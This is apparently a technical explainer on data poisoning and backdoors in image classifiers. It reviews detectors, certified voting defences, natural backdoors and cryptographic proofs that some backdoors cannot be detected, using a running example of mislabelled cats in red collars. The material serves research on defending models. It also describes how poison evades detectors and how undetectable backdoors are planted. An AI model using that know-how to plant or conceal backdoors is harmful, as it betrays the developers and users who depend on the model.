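The table shows how a detector with the same two rates would perform on other data sets. The last row uses the 40,000 pictures that Carlini and colleagues estimate an attacker could have controlled for $60.

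| Data set | Poisoned pictures | Poisoned pictures flagged | Clean pictures flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 491 | 505 | 49% |
| Cats and dogs | 100 | 98 | 203 | 33% |
| LAION-400M | 40,000 | 39,280 | 4.1 million | 1% |

False flags matter less to a developer who only wants a clean network. Removing all 996 flagged pictures discards only 2% of CIFAR-10. But the loss is uneven, because SCR flags pictures only in suspicious classes. If the target class was the only one flagged, the 505 clean pictures discarded were about a tenth of that class. Averaged over all the attacks on CIFAR-10, accuracy on the target class was 92.95% after cleaning with SCR, compared with 95.26% when the researchers removed only the poison.

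A developer who wants to know whether a particular labeller cheated needs more than a flag that is right half the time. A person could look through the 996 pictures in about 17 minutes and would easily recognise most of the false labels. This check would not help much with clean-label poison.

Flagging a whole class is more reliable than flagging a single picture. SCR flagged no classes in the unpoisoned versions of the three data sets, so it removed nothing.

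### Starting from known poison

*SAGE* needs far fewer verified pictures than SCR, but some of them have to be poisoned. In its standard setting on CIFAR-10, the developer has two clean pictures of each of the ten classes and two pictures that an expert has confirmed as poisoned. The program compares every other training picture with these 22.

For the comparison it uses a network trained on CIFAR-100, so the attacker's poison has not influenced the representations. Each verified picture *j* gets the weight wⱼ = exp(τ·simⱼ), where simⱼ measures how similar its representation is to that of the picture under inspection, and τ sets how strongly the most similar pictures count. With gⱼ = 1 for a poisoned picture and 0 for a clean one, the score is

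Σⱼ wⱼgⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ

and the program removes the picture if the score is at least 0.5.

The researchers tested SAGE against three clean-label attacks on single pictures, including feature collision and the Witches' Brew method. In every CIFAR-10 setting, SAGE found an average of at least 480 of the 500 poisoned pictures, and the attacks then succeeded at most 5% of the time. Between 35% and 51% of the pictures it removed were clean, much like the false flags in the SCR calculation. On Tiny ImageNet, it found only 126 of 250 poisoned pictures, but this still reduced one attack's success rate from 30% to 10%.

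SAGE did less well against four clean-label backdoors, reducing their success rates from around 90% to between 13% and 46%, which would leave an attacker with a usable backdoor in most cases. In the same tests, activation clustering reduced the success rate of Narcissus from 91% to 4% but that of another attack only from 90% to 89%. A developer who doesn't know which attack was used can't tell which of these results to expect.

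SAGE and SCR are hard to compare directly because they were tested on different attacks, and SAGE's tests included no false labels. They also suit different situations. To find two poisoned pictures for SAGE at a poisoning rate of 1%, an expert would have to examine about 200 random pictures and recognise poison that most professional labellers miss. SAGE therefore seems most useful after an incident, when an investigation has already found a few poisoned pictures, whereas SCR can search before anyone suspects an attack.

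A defence can also work without finding much of the poison. EPIC, another method in the SAGE tests, drops pictures that affect the network's weights in an unusual way. In one test against Witches' Brew, it removed about 20,000 of the 50,000 training pictures but only about 60 of the 500 poisoned ones. The attack then succeeded 5% of the time, the same as after SAGE removed about 900 pictures. Losing 40% of the data is a major drawback, and the network was about two percentage points less accurate than with SAGE.

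Attackers who know how a detector works can often design poison to evade it. Arguably, every detector must rely on some assumption about how poison differs from ordinary pictures.

### Letting many networks vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, limit the effect of poisoned pictures without having to find them. They divide the training data into *k* separate parts, train one network on each, and classify each new picture by a vote among the networks. A poisoned picture is in only one part, so it can change only one network's vote.

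The rule that assigns each picture to a part must depend only on that picture. Levine and Feizi add up its pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by *k*. If they assigned pictures to the parts in turn, an attacker could insert one at the start and move all the others into different parts.

Suppose that class *c* wins with n_c votes and the runner-up gets n_c′. Each vote that switches from the winner to the runner-up narrows the gap by two, so the answer cannot change as long as the attacker adds or removes at most

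(n_c − n_c′)/2

pictures, rounded down. (If a tie would go to the runner-up, one more vote has to be subtracted from the gap first.) For example, if 35 of 50 networks answer "cat" and 15 answer "dog", and a tie goes to "cat", no 10 additions or removals can change the answer. The proof counts an altered picture or a false label as two changes, because the attacker in effect removes the original and adds a new version. The guarantee would therefore cover five false labels.

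The guarantee holds for any attack, including those not yet invented. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger would not fool the same networks if they were trained on clean data.

Voting this way lowers accuracy because each network trains on only a small part of the data. Levine and Feizi also designed a version for attackers who can change only labels. In that version, all the networks share features learned from all the pictures without using their labels, and each network then uses only the labels in its own part. The table shows the accuracy of the vote and the number of changes to the training data at which half of the test pictures are still guaranteed to be classified correctly.

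| Data set | Attacker can change | Networks | Accuracy | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | anything | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | anything | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | anything | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | anything | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | labels only | 50 | 90.89% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | labels only | 250 | 90.33% | 124 |
| CIFAR-10 | labels only | 1,000 | 89.02% | 392 |

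The CIFAR-10 result is of little practical use against an attacker who can change anything. A single network trained on all the data is more than 90% accurate, so the developer would lose over 20 percentage points of accuracy to protect against nine pictures, while most attacks on CIFAR-10 use hundreds. Using more networks makes this worse, because each has too few pictures to learn from and the votes become more divided.

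The version for false labels is much more attractive because, with 1,000 networks, it loses only a few percentage points of accuracy. It also tolerates more false labels than the roughly 225 that Xu and colleagues needed for their attack on unedited pictures, though fewer than the 1,000 that Jha and colleagues used. These figures are for ordinary test pictures, so the margin could be smaller for the pictures an attacker cares about.

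This version would suit the red-collar data set, where all the pictures are genuine and only labels are false. With 250 networks, each would train on the labels of about 80 photographs, including on average fewer than one mislabelled cat in a red collar. Most of the networks therefore could not learn the collar rule. These averages suggest that the method would work, but a guarantee would depend on how the networks voted on each collared cat.

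Later work has improved the guarantees. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each picture in several networks, following a planned arrangement. The original proof assumes the worst case, in which one false label is always enough to change a network's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) examines the networks themselves and can show that some votes are harder to change, which gives a stronger guarantee for the same vote.

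There may be a limit to such improvements. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, voting defences already come within a constant factor of the best possible protection when their networks learn from as few examples as possible. Stronger protection would then depend mostly on finding networks that need less data to learn each class.

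## Whether a trigger differs from an ordinary feature

The detectors described so far all look for a difference between poisoned pictures and ordinary ones. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that no such difference exists in general. A network uses a red collar that predicts the label "dog" in the same way it uses a long muzzle, and the data do not show whether an attacker planted the collar.

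### The argument

The argument has three premises:

1. A trigger is a feature, meaning a property that a picture either has or lacks, and it helps to predict the label.
2. Ordinary data sets also contain rare features that predict a label, and some of these work as triggers.
3. Nothing in the pictures or labels records which features someone planted.

If all three are true, a program that has only the data cannot pick out the planted features unless it assumes something about ordinary data or about the attack. Older statistical methods for handling corrupted data come with guarantees, but they assume that the clean data follow a known pattern, such as a bell curve, and nobody has a comparable description of photographs.

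To illustrate the third premise, Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats and kept the label "cat". Networks trained on these pictures were more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. A photograph of a cat in a hat is unusual but possible, and the label is correct. The researchers describe their pictures as only somewhat realistic, and suggest that careful editing could make them look untouched.

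The second premise does not depend on an attacker. Adding a tennis ball to an ImageNet picture can make a network classify it as "tennis ball", and adding antlers to a CIFAR-10 picture makes a network more likely to classify it as "deer". The tennis ball is a weak example because the altered picture does contain a tennis ball. The antlers are a better example because a picture of a frog with antlers added should still be labeled "frog".

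Khaddaj and colleagues then list the assumptions behind existing defences and how each can fail.

| Assumption | Example of a defence | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned pictures have separate representations | Spectral signatures | Poison designed to overlap with clean pictures |
| The trigger is small or has a certain shape | Neural Cleanse | A hat |
| Poison does not help the network with clean pictures | Inverse Self-Paced Learning | Some clean-label attacks |
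| Common features are enough for good accuracy | Deep Partition Aggregation | Data sets in which rare features matter |

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves that no detector can work against every attacker without information about the attack, unless the data can take only a very small number of different values. The paper adds that detectors can still succeed in specific situations, as many have, so the proof does not show that any particular trigger is hard to find. For example, a bright pixel in a corner that is otherwise always dark is also a feature, but it is easy to spot.

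### Backdoors in clean networks

There is good evidence that ordinary training produces features that work as triggers. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) downloaded 56 networks that were not known to be poisoned, covering pictures, text and other data. They searched the networks for the kinds of triggers used in 20 published backdoor attacks and found 315, with at least one in every network. Existing scanners, built to find planted backdoors, found at most 65.

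One of these triggers, a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels (0.9% of the picture), made a standard ImageNet network put 93.8% of the 50,000 validation pictures into one class. A planted patch used for comparison covered 4.6% of the picture. A small trigger is therefore not a reliable sign of tampering, although Neural Cleanse uses it as one.

Tao and colleagues define a backdoor by four properties: the network is accurate on ordinary pictures, the trigger produces the chosen label, the same trigger works on most pictures of the class under attack, and a person would still classify the altered pictures as before. This definition does not require an attacker. The researchers attribute natural backdoors, which arise without one, mainly to the make-up of the training data.

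Similar classes are a common source of these triggers. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes a 25-by-25-pixel patch that made a clean network classify 78% of hummingbird images as juncos, another kind of bird. The patch resembled a junco's eye and beak. In the August 2020 round of the TrojAI competition, up to 40% of the 552 clean networks had natural backdoors that were hard to tell from planted ones. One network had to distinguish two blue octagonal signs that differed only in a small symbol, so a patch resembling the symbol was enough to change the network's classification.

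Ex-Ray, a filter by Liu and colleagues, treats a trigger as natural if it consists of the features that normally separate the two classes. It removed 78% to 100% of one scanner's false alarms, but made the scanner miss up to 30% more of the planted backdoors. This trade-off is useful for someone with many networks to check.

The two overlapping groups of researchers disagree about how much the distinction matters. Liu and colleagues argue that a buyer should discard a network with a planted backdoor but can cautiously use one with a natural backdoor. Tao and colleagues point out that an attacker can exploit both equally well. Tao and colleagues' view seems right for a security gate, where the concern is whether a trigger works. A backdoor's origin matters more to a buyer deciding whether to trust the supplier again.

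### Four versions of the red-collar data

The red-collar example shows which facts a detector can use. Suppose the same cat-and-dog classifier could have been produced in any of four ways.

| What happened | Intent to deceive | Labels of the collared animals | Likely answer for a new cat in a red collar |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dishonest labeller marks 100 collared cats "dog" | Yes | Wrong | "Dog" |
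| A careless labeller makes the same 100 mistakes | No | Wrong | "Dog" |
| Most dogs in the collection happen to wear red collars | No | Right | Sometimes "dog" |
| An attacker deliberately collects dogs in red collars | Yes | Right | Sometimes "dog" |

The dishonest and the careless labeller produce identical files, so no detector can tell the two data sets apart except by chance. The same is true of the two collections of dogs in red collars if the attacker happens to choose the same photographs. To establish intent, an investigator needs evidence from outside the data, such as messages or payments.

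The true labels distinguish the labellers' mistakes from the collections of dog images, but a detector has only the labels in the file. It needs another source for the true labels, such as a person or a trusted reference set.

The effect on the network is the easiest of the three facts to observe, at least for someone who thinks to test red collars. It is probably weaker when all the labels are right, but it can occur in all four cases, so observing it is not enough to identify the cause.

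A developer who only wants an accurate classifier can ignore intent. Correcting the false labels fixes the data whether the labeller was careless or dishonest, and adding correctly labelled images of cats in red collars should help in all four cases.

### Wrong labels as evidence

One objection is that the dishonest labeller does leave evidence, because anyone can see that the 100 animals are cats. The example of the cats in hats doesn't address this objection, since every cat in a hat kept its correct label. Khaddaj and colleagues intend their argument to cover attacks with false labels too, so the argument needs a separate defence for those attacks.

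One defence is that the person who recognises the cats is using knowledge from outside the data set. A program that has only the files might find 100 animals that look like cats, wear red collars and are labelled "dog". A rare breed of dog that resembles a cat, photographed by one owner who likes red collars, would produce the same pattern. Feldman's work on memorisation suggests that real data sets contain many such small groups, and that a network needs to learn them.

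Relying on a person's eyes therefore also requires an assumption about the data, that people can recognise what the pictures show. This assumption is very safe for cats and dogs. The objection does not refute the argument, but it makes the conclusion much less worrying for the red-collar data, because a person could check those pictures in a few hours.

The assumption is weaker where people disagree about the right label, as they did for many ImageNet pictures. It doesn't help when poisoned images are labeled correctly, and a wrong label may be an accident.

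### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

A detector has to assume something about the trigger, and Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that it is the strongest feature in the data. They measure a feature's strength by how much adding one training picture with that feature changes the network's outputs on other pictures that have it.

For a picture *z* and a training set *S′*, let f(z; S′) be the margin, which is the network's score for the picture's label minus its highest score for any other class. For a feature φ, the average margin after training on exactly *k* pictures with that feature is

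g(k) = E[f(z; S′) | S′ contains k pictures with φ, and z is not in S′]

where E denotes an average over pictures *z* that have the feature and over random training sets. The strength of the feature is then

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Suppose networks trained without any of the 100 rogue pictures give the mislabelled cats an average margin of −6, meaning they favour "cat" over the false label "dog" by 6. Training with all 100 pictures raises the average margin by 10, to +4, so the average strength of the collar is 0.1 per picture.

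If *p* pictures contain the trigger and each training run uses a random share α of the data, the assumption is that

s_trigger(αp) ≥ s_φ(αp) + δ

for every other feature φ that also occurs in *p* pictures, with δ greater than zero. Khaddaj and colleagues defend this by noting that a successful backdoor has to raise the margin from a low value to a high one, so its strength must be large at some point. If another feature were stronger, they add, it would make a better trigger, and a detector would have no reason to prefer the weaker one.

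Their program looks for the strongest feature, without knowing what it is, by estimating how much each training picture helps with every other picture. It trains 100,000 networks on random halves of the data and fits a weight w_z(i) for the effect of training picture *i* on the margin of picture *z*. A feature's strength is roughly the average weight between pictures that share it, minus the average weight of the remaining pictures on them, so the program searches for a group of pictures that help one another unusually strongly.

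Checking every possible group would take far too long, so the program starts with a random group and swaps pictures in and out as long as the total improves. It repeats this search 1,000 times for each of several group sizes and gives high scores to pictures that often end up in the final groups. The researchers removed the 10% of pictures with the highest scores (20% in one test) and trained a new network on the rest.

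The test used CIFAR-10, with small artificial patterns as triggers. The table shows how often the network still gave the true class for pictures with the trigger, so higher numbers mean a better defence.

| Labels and poisoning rate | No defence | Spectral signatures | Inverse Self-Paced Learning | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. False, 1.5% | 19.9% | 31.0% | 86.2% | 85.1% |
| 2. False, 5% | 12.9% | 13.6% | 85.8% | 83.1% |
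| 3. False, 1.5% | 49.6% | 78.2% | 85.6% | 84.1% |
| 4. False, 5% | 10.7% | 13.3% | 85.2% | 83.7% |
| 5. Correct, 1.5% | 75.6% | 85.4% | 85.9% | 83.7% |
| 6. Correct, 5% | 41.9% | 85.6% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| 7. Correct, 5%, no adversarial changes | 71.7% | 82.7% | 82.3% | 84.0% |
| 8. Correct, 10%, no adversarial changes | 52.1% | 71.9% | 71.3% | 84.7% |

The new method was the only one that stayed above 83% in every test. Inverse Self-Paced Learning, which assumes that training on poisoned images does not help a model classify clean ones, did slightly better in the first six tests but fell to 71.3% in the last. The new method lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

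The assumption held in seven of the eight tests. To check it, the researchers used the true list of poisoned pictures to calculate the trigger's strength at each training picture, then measured how well this separated poisoned pictures from clean ones. The AUC was between 0.97 and 0.999 in those seven tests but only 0.61 in the second test, which had 2,500 poisoned pictures. A random half of the data contained about 1,250 of them, enough for the network to learn the trigger so well that more examples made almost no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. When the researchers trained on random samples of 30% of the data instead, the AUC rose to 0.993.

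The collar could escape detection in the same way. If the average margin reached +4 after only 40 rogue pictures, the collar's strength would be 0.25 per picture up to that point and zero afterwards. A program that used half of the data would measure the strength at about 50 rogue pictures, where it is zero, and miss the collar. Khaddaj and colleagues recognised the problem because they knew which pictures they had poisoned. A developer without that knowledge would have to try several sample sizes, and each could require training another 100,000 networks.

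An ordinary feature can also be stronger than the trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues use a rare breed of dog as an example of a strong feature, because a few pictures of the breed quickly improve accuracy on it. They reply that a stronger feature would make a better trigger, which is reasonable for someone who wants to remove anything an attacker could exploit but less convincing for a developer who wants the classifier to recognise the breed. The program also removes a fixed share of the data, so it would discard pictures even from a data set with no poison.

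### Detectors tested on physical objects

Testing on artificial patterns favours many detectors. In their study of objects worn on the face, Wenger and colleagues tested four detectors on networks with a poisoning rate of 25%. They later repeated the test in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, using objects that were already in ordinary photographs, such as jeans, doormats and chain-link fences. The table gives the share of backdoored networks detected for Neural Cleanse and the share of poisoned pictures found for the others.

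| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 60% | 44% | 43% | 34% |
| Sunglasses | 10% | 41% | 47% | 41% |
| Tattoo, outline | 0% | 43% | 54% | 11% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 0% | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| White tape | 30% | 41% | 41% | 39% |
| Bandana | 0% | 45% | 42% | 39% |
| Objects already in photographs | 16% | 65% | 10% | 4% |

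After the researchers removed the pictures that spectral signatures had flagged and retrained the network, the attack success rate fell by less than 2% for objects on faces and by only 4% on average for objects in ordinary photographs. The face experiments had about 143 poisoned pictures, so removing 44% of them would leave about 80, which is still enough for most of these triggers to work.

Wenger and colleagues attribute the failures to the detectors' assumptions. Activation clustering relies on poisoned pictures activating different units from clean ones, but the activations were fairly similar, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.86. They suggest that the network already had features for everyday objects. STRIP failed because real objects faded too much in the blended pictures.

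The detectors probably did worse in this set-up than they would against a more typical attack. There were about 43 clean training photographs of each person, so the 143 poisoned ones made up roughly three quarters of the target class. Activation clustering usually treats the smaller group in a class as the poison, which here would have been the clean pictures. It flagged 58% to 74% of the clean pictures and a smaller percentage of the poisoned ones. In the red-collar data, only 1% of the "dog" class is poisoned, so this problem would not arise, although rare poison is harder to find for other reasons.

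A detector's success at finding squares pasted onto images is weak evidence that it would find an everyday object used as a trigger, such as the collar.

### Methods designed for natural triggers

Some newer methods deal with ordinary objects by using more information, for example by searching through pictures of real things. For *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025, first appeared at a conference in 2021), Raj, Pal and Arora collected pictures of 50 accessories, including sunglasses, hats, bow ties, masks and fake moustaches. Their program first uses trigger inversion to find an unrealistic pattern that changes the network's answer. It then looks for the accessory, position and size that best match this pattern, pastes the accessory onto clean faces and counts how many answers change.

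In tests on 50 backdoored networks, the program's top five included an accessory of the right type and colour 74% of the time, compared with 56% for a simpler search that tried each accessory in many positions. After the researchers added 101 unrelated objects to the collection, these rates fell to 68% and 38%. When the trigger was a pair of objects, such as a hat and a bow tie, the program identified the right ones only 20% of the time, but the pairs it found still fooled the networks in 89% of cases on average.

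Deciding whether a network had a backdoor at all was harder. The program's AUC was 0.82. At the threshold the researchers chose, it detected 94% of backdoored networks but also flagged five of the ten clean ones. Raj and colleagues interpret these false alarms as unintended backdoors. If they are right, the program correctly detects the effect of a trigger but cannot be used to determine how that effect arose, as one would expect from Khaddaj and colleagues' argument.

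For the red-collar classifier, a similar program could paste collars, leads and bows onto pictures of cats. This seems promising because pet accessories are much easier to list than all possible pixel patterns, but it would work only if the list included something close enough to the red collar.

Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, use knowledge of the clean data to detect poisoned networks. They imagine a consumer protection agency that poses as a customer and orders a network from a company, supplying the training data and exact instructions. The agency has already trained 14 clean networks and 14 poisoned ones in the same way. It runs the company's network on a set of pictures, measures how far the network's scores differ from those of the clean networks, and flags the network if the typical difference is too large.

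This avoids the problem of natural features. If the agency's data contain many tennis balls, its own clean networks will have learned the same shortcut, so the shortcut should not count against the company. Only a departure from the agreed data and instructions looks suspicious.

Berta and colleagues measure success with Youden's J, the share of poisoned networks caught plus the share of clean networks cleared, minus 1. Guessing scores 0 and a perfect detector scores 1. With ordinary training, the method scored 0.86 on CIFAR-10 and on ten ImageNet classes, correctly judging 26 of 28 networks. It scored 1 on both when the agency asked for adversarial training, in which the network also learns from pictures altered to fool it. Ex-Ray scored at most 0.21 on the ImageNet classes.

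The method did worse on faces, where its best score was 0.71 and some choices of test pictures gave much lower scores. It also did worse when companies knew how it worked and tried to hide the backdoor. On a mixture of ordinary and hidden backdoors, its best score was 0.72, even with 180 reference networks.

These backdoors also differed from the red collar because the attacker added whole groups of unrelated pictures, such as fruit and vegetables labelled "horse". A backdoored network had therefore learned something very different from a clean one. A rule about a few cats in red collars might change the scores much less. The method has a more basic limitation in the red-collar example, because the dishonest labeller's wrong labels would already be in the agency's own data and all its "clean" networks would share the backdoor.

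Another option is to repair a suspicious network without settling where the backdoor came from. Adithya, Samavedam and colleagues (2025), in *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense*, give a suspicious network some extra training on a small clean set, about 5% of the size of the training data. For each class *c*, the program computes a typical representation, or prototype, P_c. It then draws a direction from that prototype to the prototype P_t of the target class:

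V_c = P_t − P_c

The extra training adds a penalty when a picture's representation moves away from its own prototype in this direction. For the red-collar network, the penalty would discourage the representations of cats from moving towards those of dogs. The base method works only if the target class is known, but another version treats each class in turn as the target.

The researchers tested the repair on classifiers that recognize the faces of ten celebrities. The sunglasses were real, but the tattoos and masks were added with photo filters.

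| Trigger | Clean accuracy before and after | Attack success rate before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 93.3% → 71.7% | 86.2% → 5.0% |
| Tattoo | 78.4% → 86.5% | 72.1% → 2.4% |
| Mask | 69.2% → 63.5% | 99.7% → 3.3% |

The repair almost completely removed all three backdoors, but in the sunglasses test it left the network misclassifying more than a quarter of clean pictures. In the same test, a rival method kept clean accuracy at 89.4%, and the attack still succeeded 26.0% of the time. Ordinary extra training on the clean pictures raised accuracy to 98.3% but reduced the attack's success rate only to 74.5%.

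Such a repair can be worth trying even if the target class and the attacker's intent are uncertain. But the clean set has to be trustworthy, and someone has to decide which of its labels are right. If the set came from the same dishonest labeller, the extra training could teach the network the collar rule again.

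## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be detected

When a detector misses a backdoor, a better one might still find it. For years, researchers designed attacks to evade known detectors, then designed detectors to catch those attacks. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses cryptography to prove that no practical detector can find certain backdoors.

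### Undetectability as a game

The proofs define "undetectable" through a game. An examiner receives a network that is equally likely to be honest or backdoored and has to say which it is. An honest network is one that a particular training method produced, so a backdoor is undetectable only in comparison with that method. The examiner's advantage is

Pr(answers "backdoored" | backdoored) − Pr(answers "backdoored" | honest)

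This advantage is again Youden's J, which runs from 0 for guessing to 1 for a perfect test. An examiner with an advantage of *a* is right (1 + *a*)/2 of the time.

The strength of a proof depends on what the examiner can see. A backdoor is easier to hide from an examiner with black-box access than from one with white-box access, who can read every weight.

Whether a backdoor can be detected also depends on how much computing the examiner can do. A backdoor is computationally undetectable if no efficient method detects it noticeably better than guessing. A method is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of a number *n*, such as the length of the attacker's secret key. Its advantage over guessing is noticeable if it does not shrink faster than every power of 1/*n*. An examiner could still detect the backdoor by trying every possible key, but that would take far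 too long. Statistical undetectability is stronger because it limits the advantage of every method, however slow.

By these definitions, the red-collar rule is detectable even with black-box access. A backdoor is undetectable only if no efficient examiner can detect it, and an examiner could detect this one by showing the network three cats in red collars. A developer may never think of that test, but this makes the trigger hard to guess, not undetectable. A computer could work through a list of 500,000 pairs of features, whereas a cryptographic key has far too many possible values to try. Goldwasser and colleagues also point out that the inputs that activate an undetectable backdoor must be vanishingly rare among ordinary ones. The red-collar rule fails this condition too, because many cats wear red collars.

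### What the 2022 proofs cover

The black-box proof applies to any classifier and can be explained by analogy with digital signatures. A digital signature is a code attached to a message, which anyone can check against the message but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored network is like a guard who treats all visitors normally except those with a letter signed by the attacker. Watching the guard deal with thousands of ordinary visitors does not reveal this exception, and nobody else can forge the attacker's signature to trigger it.

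The attacker can alter any picture slightly to get a chosen answer. Without the key, it is infeasible to find even one picture on which the backdoored network and the original disagree. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Secure digital signatures rely on the same assumption.

Anyone who learns about the red collar can put one on another cat, but with the signature backdoor, seeing many of the attacker's altered pictures does not help someone make a new one.

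An examiner who reads the weights may be able to tell that this network has a backdoor, but not how to trigger it. Extra training may not remove the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can modify any network so that it gives the same answers but ordinary gradient-based training no longer changes it. But a developer who noticed that the weights never changed would have good reason to be suspicious.

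The white-box proofs cover a much narrower class of networks. These have a single hidden layer of units with random weights, and training adjusts only the weights from those units to the output. For one type, whose units compute cosines, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. Cryptographers rely on the same kind of problem for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. For the other type, whose units replace negative numbers with zero, the proof assumes that sparse PCA is hard, which here means detecting that data vary slightly too much in one hidden direction involving only a few variables.

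In these proofs, the examiner cannot tell whether the network has a backdoor, even with access to the complete network and the training data. The attacker uses the agreed data and training method, and tampers only with the random numbers that set the first layer. Checking the data would therefore not reveal the backdoor, and checking the training run would reveal it only if someone also checked whether the random numbers were genuine. Unlike with the signature backdoor, anyone who sees one altered picture next to the original can alter other pictures in the same way.

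### A theorem about deep networks

In July 2026, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved a white-box result for networks with many layers. The network has to meet three constraints:

1. The first layer multiplies the input by a fixed table of random numbers from a bell curve, which reduces the *n* numbers in the input to a smaller number *m*. Training does not change this table.
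2. The remaining layers roughly preserve distances. A small change in the numbers they receive cannot change the output very much, and a large change cannot leave the output almost the same.
3. The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, as pixel values are.

Every efficient training method that produces such networks has a backdoored version. An examiner with full access to the weights and unlimited computing power has an advantage of at most about

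√(m/n)

leaving out a constant and a logarithmic factor. If the first layer reduces a million numbers to a thousand, this comes to about 0.03, so the examiner would be right about 51.6% of the time. Bogdanov and colleagues also show that a quick test, which adds up the squares of the first layer's weights, achieves an advantage of this order. The backdoor is therefore not perfectly hidden, and the bound is close to the best possible for this method.

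The guarantee is weaker for small networks. In the researchers' demonstration, the first layer reduces 784 pixels to 256 numbers, and the formula gives 0.57 for these dimensions. The researchers leave the exact figure for particular networks to future work.

Even unlimited computing power does not help the examiner, because networks of this type have the same weakness when nobody has tampered with them. No efficient method can find this weakness, and an examiner who found it by brute force would not know whether anyone had planted it, much as finding a trigger in ordinary data does not reveal where it came from.

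The weakness is also quite different from the red-collar rule. The backdoor lets its owner turn any picture into a different one that gets almost the same output, so an altered cat would not be classified as a dog. The differences between the two pictures' pixels add up to a large total. In the theorem, each pixel value changes by only 1, which a person would hardly notice, but the demonstration used larger changes. An attacker might use such a backdoor to make a system that compares pictures overlook a difference.

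An ordinary cat-and-dog classifier does not meet the second constraint. Its last layers reduce many numbers to two scores, so some very different pictures must get nearly the same scores. The demonstration therefore used a network that turns pictures of clothing into representations instead of labels. A simple classifier using those representations was about 89% accurate.

The company that trained a network could use the same backdoor honestly, to prove that the network is its work. It would do this by producing a pair of pictures that nobody else could have found.

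### How much power the backdoor gives

A hidden backdoor is of little use to an attacker if others can get the same results without it. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore measure a backdoor's strength by comparing its owner with an outsider who has the network but not the key. Each tries to find two different inputs whose outputs are as close together as possible. The strength is the smallest distance between outputs that an outsider can reach with an efficient algorithm, divided by the distance the owner can guarantee. If it is above 1, the owner can get the outputs closer together than any such outsider can.

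In their theorem, the backdoor's strength grows exponentially with n/m. They ran a small test on a single layer that reduces 100 numbers to 10. The backdoor brought the two outputs to within 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ of each other, while the best of three search algorithms got them only to within 0.03. The researchers note that the statistical guarantee no longer holds for backdoors this strong, but they think it plausible that any test able to detect them would be too slow to use.

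By a similar measure, the lattice-based backdoor from 2022 has a strength below 1. Someone without the key can efficiently make stronger adversarial examples than the backdoor provides. Bogdanov and colleagues credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with pointing out this flaw. Goldwasser and colleagues had argued that their backdoor needed far smaller changes to a picture than natural adversarial examples do. The criticism does not affect their proof that the backdoor is undetectable, but it makes the backdoor much less worrying.

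*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, May 2026) extended white-box undetectability to pre-trained image classifiers. It guarantees only that an efficient examiner cannot distinguish the backdoored network from a slightly randomised copy of the original.

### What the proofs say about rogue labels

In all these results, the attacker runs the training or changes the weights. The dishonest labeller does neither, because the developer chooses the random numbers and trains the network. The proofs therefore do not show that the 100 rogue labels, or any other attack using only false labels, are undetectable.

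Goldwasser and colleagues briefly consider poisoned training data and suggest that it would probably not meet their definition of undetectable, because detectors such as spectral signatures can find its traces. They base this judgement on experiments, not a proof, and spectral signatures have also missed a lot of poison. Some choice of false labels might still be undetectable in the formal sense, but these papers do not give one.

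The proofs matter more to someone who buys a trained network from a supplier they don't trust. Trigger inversion and similar searches may catch many backdoors, but finding none doesn't guarantee that the network is free of them. The buyer could instead ask for a cryptographic proof that the supplier followed the agreed training method, using random numbers that the buyer provided. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training. The proof is also much less useful to a buyer who relies on the supplier's expertise to choose the method.

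### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a developer might remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. It compares this to people washing their hands without first checking them for germs.

The idea comes from work in the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers that wrap around, like the hours on a clock, and gives wrong answers for a random 15% of sums. To find x + y, the user picks a random number *u*, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it to add the two results. The *u* cancels out. All three answers are right about 0.85³, or 61%, of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result therefore almost always gives the correct sum, without the user having to find out which sums the program gets wrong.

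A backdoored network also classifies most inputs correctly but gets a few wrong. The 2024 paper gives methods that query the network on random inputs and combine the answers. Each query, taken alone, looks like an ordinary input, so an attacker could not corrupt many of the answers without noticeably lowering the network's accuracy. The methods need only black-box access, and their guarantees hold however the attacker made the network, as long as it is accurate enough on ordinary inputs, which the developer can check with a few correctly labelled examples.

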